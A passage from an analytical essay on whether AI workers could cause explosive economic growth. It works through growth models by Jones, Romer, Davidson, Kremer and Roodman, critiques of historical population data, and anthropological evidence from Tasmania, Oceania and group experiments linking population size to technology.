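If researchers duplicate each other's work, the first jump is smaller and the adjustment is slower, but the end point is the same for a given r.

Increasing the population tenfold in Jones's model, which Patel said gives explosive growth, would do so only in the year the new people arrived. With ten times as many people at work and capital's exponent at 0.3, total output would rise fivefold on the day they arrived. With a saving rate of 20% and depreciation of 5%, it would then grow by 18% a year at first, 9% after five years and 6% after ten, eventually returning to 1.4%. Output per person would halve at first but eventually reach 2.9 times its old path.

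If the number of people grew tenfold over a century, the increase would add at most about 0.7 percentage points to annual TFP growth during that century.

Patel's description fits Romer's model better, because a tenfold increase in that model would permanently keep TFP growth at 10% a year and growth in output per person at 14%. In Jones's model, a lasting rise in the growth rate requires research effort to grow faster, and superexponential growth requires the growth rate of research effort to keep rising, which human populations will not provide.

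### When output pays for researchers

AI workers could create a feedback loop in which more output pays for more AI workers, some of them find new ideas, and those ideas raise output again. Whether this loop speeds up or dies out depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find and on how much production relies on inputs that nobody can make more of.

Let X be all the inputs that investors can add to, meaning machines and AI workers, and let output be

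Y = A × X^β

Here β is the combined share of income that goes to accumulable inputs, and the remaining 1−β goes to fixed inputs such as land. Investors put a share s of output into X, and a constant fraction of the AI workers do research. Ignoring depreciation, the two growth rates are

growth of X = s × A / X^(1−β)

growth of A = d × X^λ / A^(1−φ)

where d now also absorbs the fraction of X that does research. The growth rate of X rises as long as A grows more than 1−β times as fast as X. The growth rate of A rises as long as A grows less than r times as fast as X. Both can keep rising together only if there is a gap between those two limits, so the condition for hyperbolic growth is

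r + β > 1

Erdil and Besiroglu derive the same condition in different symbols. Growth is hyperbolic if r + β exceeds 1, where r is the returns to research and β is the share of income earned by inputs that can be accumulated. If r is 0.32, fixed inputs must earn less than 32% of income. In the Solow–Swan model with AI workers and no land, β is 1 and growth is steady. Adding research makes growth accelerate for any positive r. This holds even if ideas get much harder to find, because the number of researchers now grows with output.

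Kremer took one third as a high estimate of land's share of income, based on sharecropping contracts. An economy with that share would narrowly fail the condition, but land earns much less than a third of income in modern economies. Its share might rise again if AI workers became plentiful and land did not.

An economy that meets the condition may accelerate quickly or slowly. The next table shows how long annual growth takes to rise from 30% to 60% in an economy already on its accelerating path, again with λ at 1 and no depreciation.

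| Share of income going to fixed inputs | Years for growth to rise from 30% to 60% |
|---|---|
| 0% | 9 |
| 10% | 12 |
| 20% | 20 |
| 30% | about 100 |
| 40% | never; growth slows down |

Each further doubling of the growth rate takes half as long as the one before. If the economy starts at 3% instead, every figure is ten times larger, so growth takes about 85 years to rise from 3% to 6%, even with no fixed inputs. The research loop alone is therefore slow to lift growth above ordinary rates. Forecasts of explosive growth within a decade or two of AI workers arriving rely mostly on cheap hardware, or on the temporary surge when research effort first jumps.

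The condition also explains why growth isn't already hyperbolic. Machines can be accumulated today, but most labour can't. Davidson puts capital's share at 40% in both production and research, so machines contribute 0.40 through production and 0.13 through research (0.4 times 0.32), a total of 0.53. Capital's share would have to reach about three quarters in both activities for the total to exceed 1.

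The effect on growth depends heavily on which jobs AI takes over. If AI does all the research but people still do everything else, β is only 0.3, the machoines' share of income in production, and the total is 0.62. With 1% population growth, long-run TFP growth nearly doubles, from 0.32% to 0.59% a year, but it doesn't accelerate. Discoveries would surge and then settle down, because human labour in the rest of the economy would limit the money available for more AI scientists.

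Davidson expects this case to lead to explosive growth anyway. His favourite reason is that automating a job is itself a research problem, so AI researchers would go on to automate production. He also notes that research yields far greater returns in computing than in the economy as a whole. The estimates he cites put φ at 0.8 for computer hardware and 0.85 for machine-learning software, which correspond to values of r of 5 and nearly 7. If these estimates are right, growth in the number of AI workers could accelerate even while ideas elsewhere get harder to find. The first reason is the stronger one for office work. For physical work, it holds only if the AI researchers are good at robotics and the robots are cheap to build.

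### A model in which AI is only a tool

Almeida and colleagues, by contrast, find that a growth explosion requires a narrow and "perhaps unlikely" set of parameter values. Their models treat AI as a stock of algorithms that makes human researchers more productive. The number of researchers grows only as fast as the human population, and higher output does not increase it.

The main version of the model has two kinds of ideas, ordinary technology and AI algorithms, and each makes research on the other more productive. If the number of researchers grows by 1% a year, ordinary technology improves by 1.6% a year in the long run and algorithms by 5.2%. If the number of researchers shrinks by 1% a year, both rates turn negative. When the model uses official projections of American population growth, which fall from 0.5% a year to −1% over the century, the growth of ideas falls too. AI can cause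 a burst of rapid progress, but in the most dramatic simulation the burst lasts only about ten years.

"Unlikely" is too strong a word for the parameter values that produce an explosion in this version of the model. An explosion requires the returns to research in the two fields, multiplied together, to exceed 1. The paper's figures are 0.26 for ordinary technology and 2 for algorithms, which give 0.52. The figure of 2 comes from an estimate for semiconductors by Bloom and his colleagues. Davidson's report gives a φ of 0.8 for computer hardware, also from their work. Using that value in the model raises the return for algorithms from 2 to 4 and the product to 1.03, just enough for an explosion even with humans as the only researchers. If researchers never duplicate each other's work, the product is 1.6.

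More importantly, the paper doesn't test the case that Patel and Cowen were arguing about. It sets aside artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any human's work, as science fiction. It also accepts that such an AI would allow labour to be accumulated, and that growth would then explode in the standard models. The paper is therefore good evidence that growth stays tied to population when AI only assists researchers, but it has little bearing on AI workers.

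### Davidson's 2021 report and its reviewers

Davidson made the fullest early case that AI could bring explosive growth this century. His central argument is that before about 1880, higher output supported more people, who had more ideas, so growth sped up. Richer families then began to have fewer children, which broke this feedback loop, and AI workers would restore it. He adds that ordinary growth models also predict explosive growth once capital can replace labour. He also argues that because growth has accelerated several times before, even someone who distrusts all the models has no good reason to rule out another acceleration.

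The main text puts the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at more than 10%. An appendix gives about 30%, and the arithmetic behind it is simple:

- a 45% chance that by 2080 AI can do anything a top remote worker can do
- an 80% chance that such AI would tend to cause explosive growth
- a 75% chance that no unforeseen bottleneck prevents it

These three numbers multiply to 27%. Davidson says that on another day he might have said 15% or 60%. Erdil and Besiroglu describe his 30% as conditional on advanced AI, but the conditional figure is 60%. The 45% is the most outdated, because AI has progressed much faster since 2021 than he allowed for. Raising it to 90% without changing the other two would give 54%. His reviewers mostly challenged those other two, which are judgements about economics.

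In *Comments on “Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?”*, Benjamin Jones, who has written about AI and growth with Charles Jones, called 30% growth "very unlikely". He objected to the argument that because growth rose tenfold in the past, from 0.3% to 3%, it might rise tenfold again, to 30%. If early growth was 0.03%, the increase was a hundredfold, and by the same logic 300% growth would be possible. He argued that history shows only that growth can rise by about three percentage points.

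Davidson conceded part of this and said he would rely less on the ratio. But he pointed out that an economist in 1600 could have used the same reasoning to dismiss growth of 3%. Both points are fair, and together they make the historical ratio very weak evidence. The prediction of 30% growth doesn't depend on the ratio, because it can be derived from the price of AI workers and the saving rate.

Benjamin Jones also asked what 30% growth would mean in practice. Incomes would rise roughly a thousandfold in 25 years, whereas American incomes today are about a hundred times what a person needs to survive. New equipment would have to replace almost everything now in use, and the owners of the old equipment and the workers trained on it would resist the change. Davidson replied that much early progress fed more people instead of making them richer, so comparing incomes understates that early progress.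 He preferred to describe ten years of 30% growth as equal to about a century of recent progress. Jones accepted that a decade of such growth was more plausible than a much longer period.

Davidson argued that even if displaced workers resisted automation, a single region that allowed full automation would grow so fast that others would copy it or be overtaken. That seems right over several decades but is less convincing over one decade, since most of the world has been slow to adopt existing technologies.

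They disagreed most sharply about bottlenecks. Benjamin Jones wrote that more self-driving cars don't get anyone across town faster and may cause traffic jams. An AI physicist with a new theory might have to wait years for a bigger particle collider. In the model, waiting for experiments lowers r, because extra researchers add little while they all wait for the same result. A task that AI can't do works like a fixed input. The condition r + β > 1 assumes that the income share of fixed inputs stays constant. If the task is a weak link, its share rises as everything else gets cheaper, and once that share passes 32%, the acceleration stops.

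Estimates differ on how far output would rise before that happens. Benjamin Jones calculated that if AI made half of all tasks infinitely productive, income per person would rise by only 50%. Davidson got a fourfold rise. The gap comes from the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Davidson used an elasticity of two thirds, and in his formula a 50% gain corresponds to about 0.37. If the change took five years, a fourfold rise would mean growth of 32% a year and a 50% rise would mean 8%. Whether automating half of all tasks would produce a short growth explosion or only five years of strong growth therefore depends on the elasticity, which the two economists didn't settle.

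Anton Korinek, in *Comments on GWP Growth*, was more sympathetic. He agreed that superexponential growth is worth taking seriously over periods that matter to people, though not forever. He persuaded Davidson to state his argument in terms of all accumulable inputs instead of labour alone, which is the form of the condition above. But he warned that growth laws describe patterns whose causes nobody fully understands. He gave the example of the largest animals, whose size increased at an accelerating rate until the dinosaurs. Extrapolating that trend would predict animals big enough to reach the Moon.

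Korinek also doubted that an AI takeoff would show up in GDP. He imagined two islands, one of humans and one of AIs. The humans sell oil and buy marvellous AI services, which make up only a small part of what they consume. The AI island's economy nearly doubles every year, while human GDP grows modestly, held back by rising energy prices. GDP counts the construction of data centres as investment, so it would reflect a boom in AI workers to some extent. But it would leave out the energy and maintenance that AIs use for themselves, because statisticians treat these as a cost of production and not as anyone's consumption.

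## World population and output over ten thousand years

Davidson's argument that AI workers would restore an old feedback loop assumes that the loop once existed. If larger populations produced more ideas, and those ideas made it possible to feed more people, then population should have grown faster as it got larger. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer built a model of this process and tested it on a million years of population estimates.

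### Kremer's model

Kremer, in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, starts from an economy that produces everything with people and land:

Y = A × P^β × T^(1−β)

Here P is the number of people, T is the amount of land and β is the exponent on people. The amount of land never changes, so we can set T to 1. Income per person is then

Y / P = A / P^(1−β)

which falls as the land gets more crowded.

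The economy is Malthusian, which means that population grows until income per person is back at subsistence. If subsistence income is m, then P^(1−β) always returns to A/m, and population can grow only as fast as technology allows:

growth of P = growth of A / (1−β)

With land's exponent at a third, a 1% improvement in farming supports about 3% more people, and nobody ends up richer.

Kremer then assumes that each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many other people there are. This gives Romer's equation with the whole population as researchers:

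growth of A = d × P

Putting one equation into the other gives the result:

growth of P = d × P / (1−β)

This is hyperbolic growth with B = 1.

Ideas may get harder to find, so Kremer also tried Jones's more general research equation. Population then grows at a rate proportional to

P^(λ − (1−β)(1−φ))

The exponent on P is Roodman's B. When φ is below 1, B is positive exactly when r + β exceeds 1, which is also the condition for growth to accelerate in an economy with AI workers. The condition is the same because more food leads to more people in a Malthusian economy, which makes people an accumulable input, like AI workers. If each invention adds the same absolute amount to technology (λ = 1 and φ = 0), B is two thirds.

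### The population record

Thirty-three years before Kremer, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, had already fitted a hyperbola to world population. They had no economic model. According to Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, they used 24 historical estimates. Their curve was close to

P = C / (D − t)

where C is a constant, t is the year and D is the date of infinity, late in 2026. On this curve the next doubling always takes half the time that remains before D. In 1960 that was about 33 years, and by 2016 it was about five. They assumed away nuclear war and food shortages, as Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* reported.

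The exact day, Friday 13 November, was a joke. It was von Foerster's birthday, and the paper's margin of error was five and a half years either way, as the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen explained to Gibbs (2026) in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*. If the curve passes through the 1960 population of 3.0 billion, it gives 5.5 billion for 1990, close to the true figure of 5.3 billion, but 29 billion for 2020, when fewer than 8 billion people were alive. Rocha (2026), who discussed the paper with von Foerster, says in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation* that von Foerster never expected the curve to hold and thought that some social or ecological mechanism would regulate population first.

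Kremer had 37 periods of data, starting with 125,000 early humans a million years ago and ending with 5.3 billion people in 1990. He regressed population growth in each period on population at its start. Each extra billion people was associated with 0.52 percentage points of extra annual growth, and the fitted line passed almost exactly through zero, as the model requires. The line explained 92% of the variation in growth. Giving long periods more weight lowered that to 62% but hardly changed the slope, and three other sets of population estimates gave slopes between 0.50 and 0.82. When he estimated B from the data instead of fixing it, he got values from 0.91 to 1.43.

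These results are weaker than they look, because nearly all the variation in growth comes from the last two centuries. Suppose population had grown by 0.1% a year until 1800 and by 1.2% since, for reasons unrelated to its size. A regression of those two growth rates on Kremer's population figures would still have a slope of 0.38 and account for 71% of the variation. The real data fit better, mainly because growth kept rising between 1800 and 1960. But a good fit over the whole period would be likely even if the loop had never operated.

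Ancient growth was also so slow that large proportional errors in predicting it barely affect the regression's fit. Kremer's figure for the year 1 is 170 million people. If population had grown from there exactly as his fitted slope implies, it would have reached infinity in about 1123. It actually grew less than half as fast as the slope implies over the 1,400 years after the year 1. Plagues and wars explain some of the gap, and Kremer names the Black Death and the Mongol conquests. But the regression is not a demanding test of a model of premodern growth if the model can fit well and still be wrong by a factor of two for that long.

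### Roodman's model of world output

David Roodman studied output instead of population because he thinks output better measures an economy's capacity to innovate. His series, which he describes in a post for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), begins in 10,000 BCE with 4 million people each producing $400 a year in 1990 dollars, or $1.6 billion in total. It ends in 2019 at $73.6 trillion.

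The Black Death reduced the population for generations, because the people it killed had no more children. Ordinary curve-fitting leaves out such lasting effects because it treats each departure from the curve as a separate error that has no effect on the next period. Roodman therefore added random shocks to the equation dy/dt = s × y^(1+B) at every moment, so that each shock changes the starting point for later growth. He estimated s, B and the size of the shocks together, then simulated 10,000 alternative histories.

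Using this method, he estimated B at 0.55. Chance made the simulated histories differ widely. In one of the first 20, output exploded by 3000 BCE, while in others it still hadn't by 5000 CE. When the simulations started from the real output of 2019, the median date at which output became infinite was 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either side.

The 2047 date deserves little weight. For output to follow a hyperbola with B at 0.55 and reach infinity in 2047, it would have to have been growing by about 6.5% a year in 2019. But by Roodman's figures, world output doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is 3.7% a year. A curve that starts from a realistic growth rate of 3% takes 61 years to reach infinity, as calculated in the first section.

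Roodman found the same problem with a more careful test. He refitted the model using only the data before a given date, and compared its simulations with what happened next. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than in at least 90% of the simulations. The four most recent figures, all since 1990, were low. If the model were right, the results would have been scattered evenly across the simulated range. He concluded that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past and that recent growth has been slower and steadier than the long-run pattern implies.

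### How much of the early data is guesswork

The most thorough critique is Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020). Garfinkel believes Kremer's figures for 10,000 BCE to 400 BCE come from a single speculative paragraph in a much older book. He found "very little empirical support" for hyperbolic growth before the Industrial Revolution.

Most of Kremer's numbers come from an atlas of population history that Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones published in 1978. Roodman quotes them on the early figures: "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." They included figures for north-west Africa before the nineteenth century, although they wrote that there was really nothing on which to base a calculation.

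Population estimates are uncertain even for well-studied places. Serious estimates of the Roman Empire's population under Augustus differ by a factor of three, and those for the Americas in 1492 by a factor of twenty, according to Book and Sword's *Economists vs Historians on Economic History* (2015). The series in Kremer's own appendix differ about as much. For 4000 BCE, McEvedy and Jones estimate a world population of 7 million, while Edward Deevey estimates 86.5 million. In Deevey's series, population growth slows sharply after that date.

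Kremer argued that random errors would work against his model. If an estimate is too low, growth in the following period will look too high, so low populations will seem to go with fast growth. This is a good defence of the regression, but it doesn't apply to the simpler comparison he also relies on, between average growth before and after the year 1. If the estimate for the year 1 is too low, growth before it looks too slow and growth after it looks too fast, so growth appears to accelerate. The table keeps Kremer's figures for 10,000 BCE (4 million) and 1600 (545 million) and changes only the figure for the year 1. The alternatives are Colin Clark's estimate, which is for the year 14, and the midpoint of John Durand's range.

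| Population in the year 1 | Annual growth, 10,000 BCE to year 1 | Annual growth, year 1 to 1600 |
|---|---|---|
| 170 million (McEvedy and Jones) | 0.037% | 0.073% |
| 256 million (Clark) | 0.042% | 0.047% |
| 300 million (Durand) | 0.043% | 0.037% |

The growth rate doubled after the year 1 if McEvedy and Jones's figure is right, but fell if Durand's is. Nobody knows the true number well enough to choose between them, so we can't tell from the record whether growth accelerated between the spread of farming and 1600.

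Data on output don't provide an independent check. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* examines economist Brad DeLong's output series and finds that growth rates rise roughly in line with the size of the economy. But most people lived near subsistence before 1800, so an early output series is mostly a population series multiplied by a roughly constant income. The population estimates also share sources. Angus Maddison, whose figures economists use widely, relied heavily on McEvedy and Jones for the years before 1500, according to What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023).

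Garfinkel also looked at archaeological estimates of past populations, which are based on the number of human remains, charcoal samples and similar finds from each period. These regional series often show a burst of rapid growth rather than a gradual acceleration, and the archaeologists tend to link the burst to the start of intensive farming. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, commenting on the paper, doubted that the method could track a population that was changing how it lived, because people who settle down leave different things behind. Garfinkel thought there was a one-in-three chance that the series are close to useless for this question.

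### Does B have to equal 1?

Garfinkel mostly tested the strict version of the claim, in which the growth rate is proportional to size. Roodman replied that this was the wrong version to test, because growth accelerates whenever B is above zero. Garfinkel accepted the criticism.

The reply is right, but the early evidence is still inconclusive. When Garfinkel estimated B from population data up to 1700, his confidence interval ran from about −0.2 to 0.5. That range excludes Kremer's value of 1 but includes both zero and values that would eventually produce an explosion.

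Kremer reported that population was a statistically significant predictor of growth at every date after 4000 BCE if long periods got more weight. Garfinkel got a similar result, but found that it depended mostly on one observation, the very slow growth between 10,000 and 5000 BCE. Without that observation, B wasn't significantly above zero until roughly the Industrial Revolution.

### Smooth acceleration or a few jumps

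In 2000, Robin Hanson instead divided history into three phases of exponential growth: hunting, farming and industry. Growth in each phase was more than a hundred times as fast as in the one before. Kremer's population figures show roughly the same steps. Before farming, population took about 95,000 years or more to double. Between 10,000 BCE and 1600, it doubled every 1,000 to 1,900 years. World output now doubles in about 20 years.

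A sequence like this can look smooth. Farmers were a tiny part of humanity at first, so their faster growth hardly affected the total until they became numerous. The same happens in the earlier example where the number of AI workers grows by 30% a year alongside a much larger human workforce.

Christiano preferred a model of continuous acceleration with random ups and downs. He pointed out that three exponentials need more parameters than a hyperbola, so they ought to fit better even if they are wrong. They also fit badly after 1500, where the data are best. In Kremer's figures, annual population growth was 0.25% in the sixteenth century, 0.33% in the early eighteenth, 0.58% in the early nineteenth and 2% in the 1960s. A single jump from one constant rate to another wouldn't produce this series of increases.

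Garfinkel answered that a transition between phases could easily take several centuries and needn't follow any simple curve. Potatoes and maize from the Americas also raised food production elsewhere after 1500, which he saw as partly a lucky accident. He found it plausible that societies of foragers, farmers and factory workers grow at different rates for different reasons. For instance, mobile foragers can't accumulate much equipment, and farmers before 1800 depended on plants and animals for most of their energy.

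He gave the example of the economic historian Robert Allen's account of the Industrial Revolution, in which expanding trade raised wages in England, high wages made it profitable to invent labour-saving machines, and cheap coal made the machines affordable to run. Neither high wages nor cheap coal follows from a large world population.

Both sides agreed that the evidence left much open to interpretation. In Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, Holden Karnofsky calls continuous acceleration a reasonable though ambiguous fit. His assessment seems fair for the years since 1500 but too generous for earlier years.

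The choice between the two descriptions matters less for forecasting than it might seem, because growth that has jumped twice could jump again. Garfinkel thought that a forecaster who knew only about the two jumps should put the chance of another above 50%. Hanson suggested that output might double in days or weeks in the next phase. Two earlier transitions are far too few to support that figure, but his account doesn't predict that growth will stay at 3%.

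In Kremer's model, a larger population makes growth speed up, so a very large number of AI researchers should do the same. In Hanson's description, growth speeds up when people find a new way of producing things. AI might be one, but adding workers to the old way wouldn't be enough.

### Why the pattern ended around 1960

Scott Alexander's Slate Star Codex essay *1960* plots how long the world economy took to double at each date. The points fall close to a straight line until about 1960, when the doubling time stopped falling. If the line had continued, it would have reached zero early in the twenty-first century.

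Population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020. But Kremer's fitted slope would imply growth of 4.2% a year for today's population of just over 8 billion. Famine and overcrowding had little to do with the slowdown. Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster hadn't allowed for people choosing to have fewer children. Demographers use the term "demographic transition" for the change from many births and early deaths to few births and long lives.

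Kremer could derive this slowdown by dropping the simple model's unrealistic assumption that population adjusts instantly to new technology. In the full version of his model, population takes time to adjust, and its growth rate depends on income. At subsistence, population doesn't grow. As income rises above that level, people have more surviving children, but beyond a certain income they have fewer.

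While technology improves slowly, population nearly keeps up and income stays close to subsistence. As technology improves faster, population has to grow faster to keep up, and it does so only if people are a little richer, so income rises slowly. Eventually technology improves too quickly for population to keep up at any income. Income then rises much faster and passes the level above which people have fewer children, and population growth falls.

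Kremer lists several explanations for the smaller families. When wages rise, especially women's wages, parents give up more income to spend time on children, and parents who pay for more schooling may prefer fewer children. His model doesn't depend on which of these is right. But population growth had already been falling for two decades when he published, so the model explained a known decline rather than predicting it.

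After the demographic transition, rising output no longer led to faster population growth, but this isn't evidence that people had stopped producing ideas. This is why Davidson expects AI workers to restart the feedback loop between output and ideas, and Roodman also considers AI the most plausible route to another economic explosion. The failure of the 1960 forecast is therefore weak evidence against superexponential growth with AI workers, whose numbers don't depend on how many children people choose to have.

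### People, technology and cause

In a Malthusian economy, population depends on technology, so the two always rise together. If land's exponent is a third, a world with twice as many people also has 26% better technology. If growth is faster in that world, it could be because more people are having ideas or because better technology makes the next invention easier. Even perfect population data couldn't separate these explanations, because in a single series for the whole world, population and technology never change independently.

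Kremer used modern data to get around this difficulty. If population had no effect, φ would have to be about 4 to produce the historical pattern. Each doubling of technology would then make it improve eight times as fast. Technology roughly doubled in the decades after the Second World War without any such acceleration. This is a strong argument against that alternative, provided that the same research equation applied in 3000 BCE and in 1960. Kremer admitted that φ could have been about 4 until recently and then dropped below 1, but thought this less plausible than a model in which research needs people.

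The argument doesn't rule out outside causes, such as wider trade, literacy or better government, that raised both population and the pace of invention. Roodman would count many of these as technology, which economists define as anything that gets more output from the same inputs. Larger populations may also try out more institutions. This reply may be right, but such a broad definition makes the theory harder to test, because almost any cause of growth can then count as an idea somebody had.

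Modern data are also hard to reconcile with the model. Kremer assumed recent TFP growth of 2% a year and population growth of 1%, and combined these with the historical pattern to get λ = 1.2 and φ = 0.4. Those values make r equal to 2, about six times the 0.32 that Bloom, Jones and their colleagues found in American data. Kremer's figure is probably too high, because the number of researchers has grown much faster than the population. But if r is 0.32, λ is 1 and land's exponent is a third, then B is −0.03, and population would have grown at an almost constant rate rather than accelerating.

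Garfinkel likewise notes that the model may stop predicting hyperbolic growth if one estimates a key parameter from recent data. The result is also sensitive to land's share of income. Kremer's version with capital and a land share of 10% gives a B of 0.69 for the same r. Roodman's estimate of 0.55 lies between the two values of B, and it corresponds to an r of 0.74 if land's exponent is one third.

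The world data are therefore consistent with a large effect of population on ideas, and hard to reconcile with models in which growth has always been constant. They don't show how large that effect was or whether it was the main cause. A better test would compare places that started with the same technology but different numbers of people. Kremer found such places in the lands that rising seas separated after the last ice age.

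## Isolated societies, group experiments and migration shocks

Before about 10,000 BCE, people could walk from Siberia to Alaska and from Australia to Tasmania. Then the ice sheets melted and the rising sea covered the land bridges. Kremer treated this as a natural experiment, an event that happens to create a comparison useful to researchers. He assumed that the separated regions started with similar technology and with populations proportional to their land area. If ideas come from people, the regions with more land should then have developed technology faster.

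### Five separate regions

Among regions isolated from one another, the larger ones had more advanced technology by 1500. The Old World had the most advanced, followed by the Americas, which had farming, cities and elaborate calendars. Mainland Australians were hunter-gatherers, and Tasmanians lacked even the mainland's boomerangs and spear-throwers. On Flinders Island, a much smaller island near Tasmania, the inhabitants died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated them. Kremer calculated that if population had no effect on technology, the chance of the four inhabited regions ranking in order of size would be 1 in 24, or 1 in 120 with Flinders Island included.

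These odds overstate the evidence, because a large landmass has other advantages, such as more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate. A drought or an epidemic can also wipe out a tiny island population, whatever tools it has. Five cases are too few to separate these explanations.

Kremer also used his model to predict population densities, after choosing its growth parameter to match the Old World.

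| Region | Land (million km²) | People per km², about 1500 | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 (matched by design) |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.018 to 0.074 | 0.031 |

The Americas had more than six times the predicted density, even though Kremer used a low population estimate for them. His growth parameter is also about six times the slope he found in the world population data. Raising the parameter by 1% would have made the Old World's population infinite before 1500, and lowering it by 1% would have given a density of 1.9 instead of 4.85. Kremer admitted that the exercise needed "heroic assumptions". The ranking is modest evidence that larger populations produce more technology, but the predicted densities add almost nothing to that evidence.

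### What happened in Tasmania

Tasmania is the most interesting of the five cases because its people may have lost technology they once had. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, built a model of how that could happen. Everyone tries to copy the most skilled person. Most copies are worse than the original, but a few turn out better through luck or experiment, and a larger group is more likely to include one of those. The average skill changes in each generation by

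v × (0.577 + ln N) − h

where N is the number of people who learn from each other, h is how far a typical copy falls short of the original, and v is how much copies vary. If N is too small, the skill gets worse with every generation. Skills that are hard to copy have a high h and need a larger population to survive.

Henrich put N at about 800 for Tasmania, based on an estimated 4,000 inhabitants and allowing for children, older people and the division of work between men and women. With 800 learners, people would gradually lose any skill whose h is more than 7.3 times its v, compared with 8.9 times for 4,000 learners. A fivefold cut in N therefore threatens only the hardest skills, which fits Henrich's observation that Tasmanian stone tools improved slightly while other technology declined.

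Because Henrich's model uses the logarithm of population, doubling the population adds the same amount to the pace of improvement whether there are 800 people or 4 billion, whereas in Kremer's model it doubles the pace. If h and v stay constant and population rises in proportion to skill, population growth still speeds up under Henrich's equation, but population never becomes infinite in finite time. Evidence for Henrich's model is therefore not evidence for hyperbolic growth.

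The archaeological evidence for losses is strongest for bone tools. At the Rocky Cape site, there were three stone tools for every bone tool 7,000 years ago and 15 for every bone tool 4,000 years ago. Bone tools then disappeared from the record. Fish bones also disappeared, although one archaeologist thinks the earlier ones came from the stomachs of butchered seals. When Europeans arrived, Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tool, while mainland Australians had most of these and hundreds more.

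A cold climate doesn't explain the difference. Henrich compared Tasmania with Tierra del Fuego, which is colder and had similar animals to hunt. The Fuegians made bone-tipped arrows in 14 steps with seven tools. They were at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and stayed in contact with larger groups to the north.

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, answered that bone points are the only artefact that Tasmanians are known to have stopped making. Bone points are easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. Tasmanians went on making woven baskets and bark canoes, which are harder. This is a serious problem for Henrich's explanation, because if small populations lose their hardest skills first, Tasmanians should have lost canoes before bone points. The other missing tools, such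 as boomerangs, may never have existed in Tasmania. Their absence could still fit Kremer's theory, since mainlanders may have invented more after the separation, but it wouldn't be evidence of loss.

Vaesen and colleagues also objected to the assumption that everyone copies the best performer. If children copy only their parents, or everyone copies the majority, population size has no effect on skill. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues replied later that year in a letter, *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, pointing out that the 2004 model already allowed for some copying of parents. If people copy the best performer even occasionally, skills change more slowly but the population needed to maintain them is the same. They cited the Aka of central Africa, where boys learn most skills from their parents but learn elephant hunting from great hunters. Their answer about learning is convincing,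 but they left the dispute over Tasmania's tools for a separate paper.

### Counting tools across many societies

One island can't settle the question, so anthropologists have also compared larger samples. Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd's *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* (2010) compares the fishing and shellfish-gathering equipment of ten Pacific island groups around the time of early European contact. Kline and Boyd counted both the tools and their working parts. According to the science writer Matt Ridley, a stick for prying clams off a reef scored 1, while a bamboo crab trap with a baited lever scored 16.

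Among Pacific island societies, larger populations had more kinds of tools, and their tools had more parts. Hawaii, the largest with 275,000 people, had 71 kinds of tools, while Malekula, the smallest with 1,100, had 13. That difference works out to about 24% more kinds of tools for each doubling of population. Islands are useful for this comparison because the sea limits contact between populations, although Pacific islanders also travelled long distances to trade.

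The sample has only ten cases, and Hawaii is far larger than the rest. Read (2012) argued that neither the Tasmanian nor the Oceanian data support Henrich's model. In a wider sample of hunter-gatherers, he found that tool complexity depended on the risk of running out of food combined with how often people moved.

Collard, Buchanan and colleagues (2013), in *Risk, mobility or population size?*, tested whether larger populations had more technology, using 85 hunter-gatherer groups in western North America. Each group had between 20 and 53 of the 99 technological traits they checked for. The number of traits had a correlation of −0.22 with population, where the hypothesis predicted a positive one, but this was not statistically significant after they corrected for testing several variables. Groups with drier dry seasons had more technology, which suggests that people develop tools to cope with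 risk, but rainfall in the driest month explained only 13% of the variation.

Henrich and colleagues objected that the relevant population is everyone who shares knowledge, which may be far larger than the local group. The sample treats nine Shoshone groups as separate cases, although Shoshone groups intermarried and held rituals together. Some northern Californian groups used a common shell currency. Counting such connected groups separately is like testing whether large American cities have more kinds of tools than small ones, even though the cities share knowledge.

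The population figures are also doubtful. Henrich and colleagues compared 15 of them with another source, and only one matched. For the Mono Lake Paiute, the estimates were 170 and 7,032. Such errors could easily hide a positive effect, but random errors alone wouldn't be expected to turn it negative. The null result is therefore weak evidence against an effect of the total connected population, and better evidence that a local group's size matters little when its neighbours share what they know.

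The same research team got a positive result for farmers and herders. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) studied the food-producing tools of 40 groups around the world. Population explained 27% of the variation in the number of tools and 39% in the number of parts, and controlling for climate made little difference. The team suggested that population may matter only above some threshold, since many of these groups were larger than the largest hunter-gatherer group in an earlier sample (about 12,000 people).

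Vaesen and colleagues noted that larger societies also have more specialists, such as blacksmiths, who have time to master complex tools. Causation may also run the other way, because in a Malthusian economy better tools lead to a larger population.

Vaesen and colleagues counted eight adequate tests of the population theory and found that only this study and Kline and Boyd's supported it. Henrich and colleagues replied that several of the six negative studies reuse the same data and that one contains no test. Because the studies overlap so much, we can learn little from the count.

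### Groups in the laboratory

Experiments avoid the problem of cause and effect because the researcher sets the group size. Science News Explores' *Bigger groups make better tools* describes the best-known one, for which Maxime Derex and colleagues recruited 366 male students in 2013 to play a computer game in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. Each player saw how to make a simple tool that earned a little and a complex one that earned more but was easier to get wrong. Players could then see how well others in their group had done and choose whom to copy.

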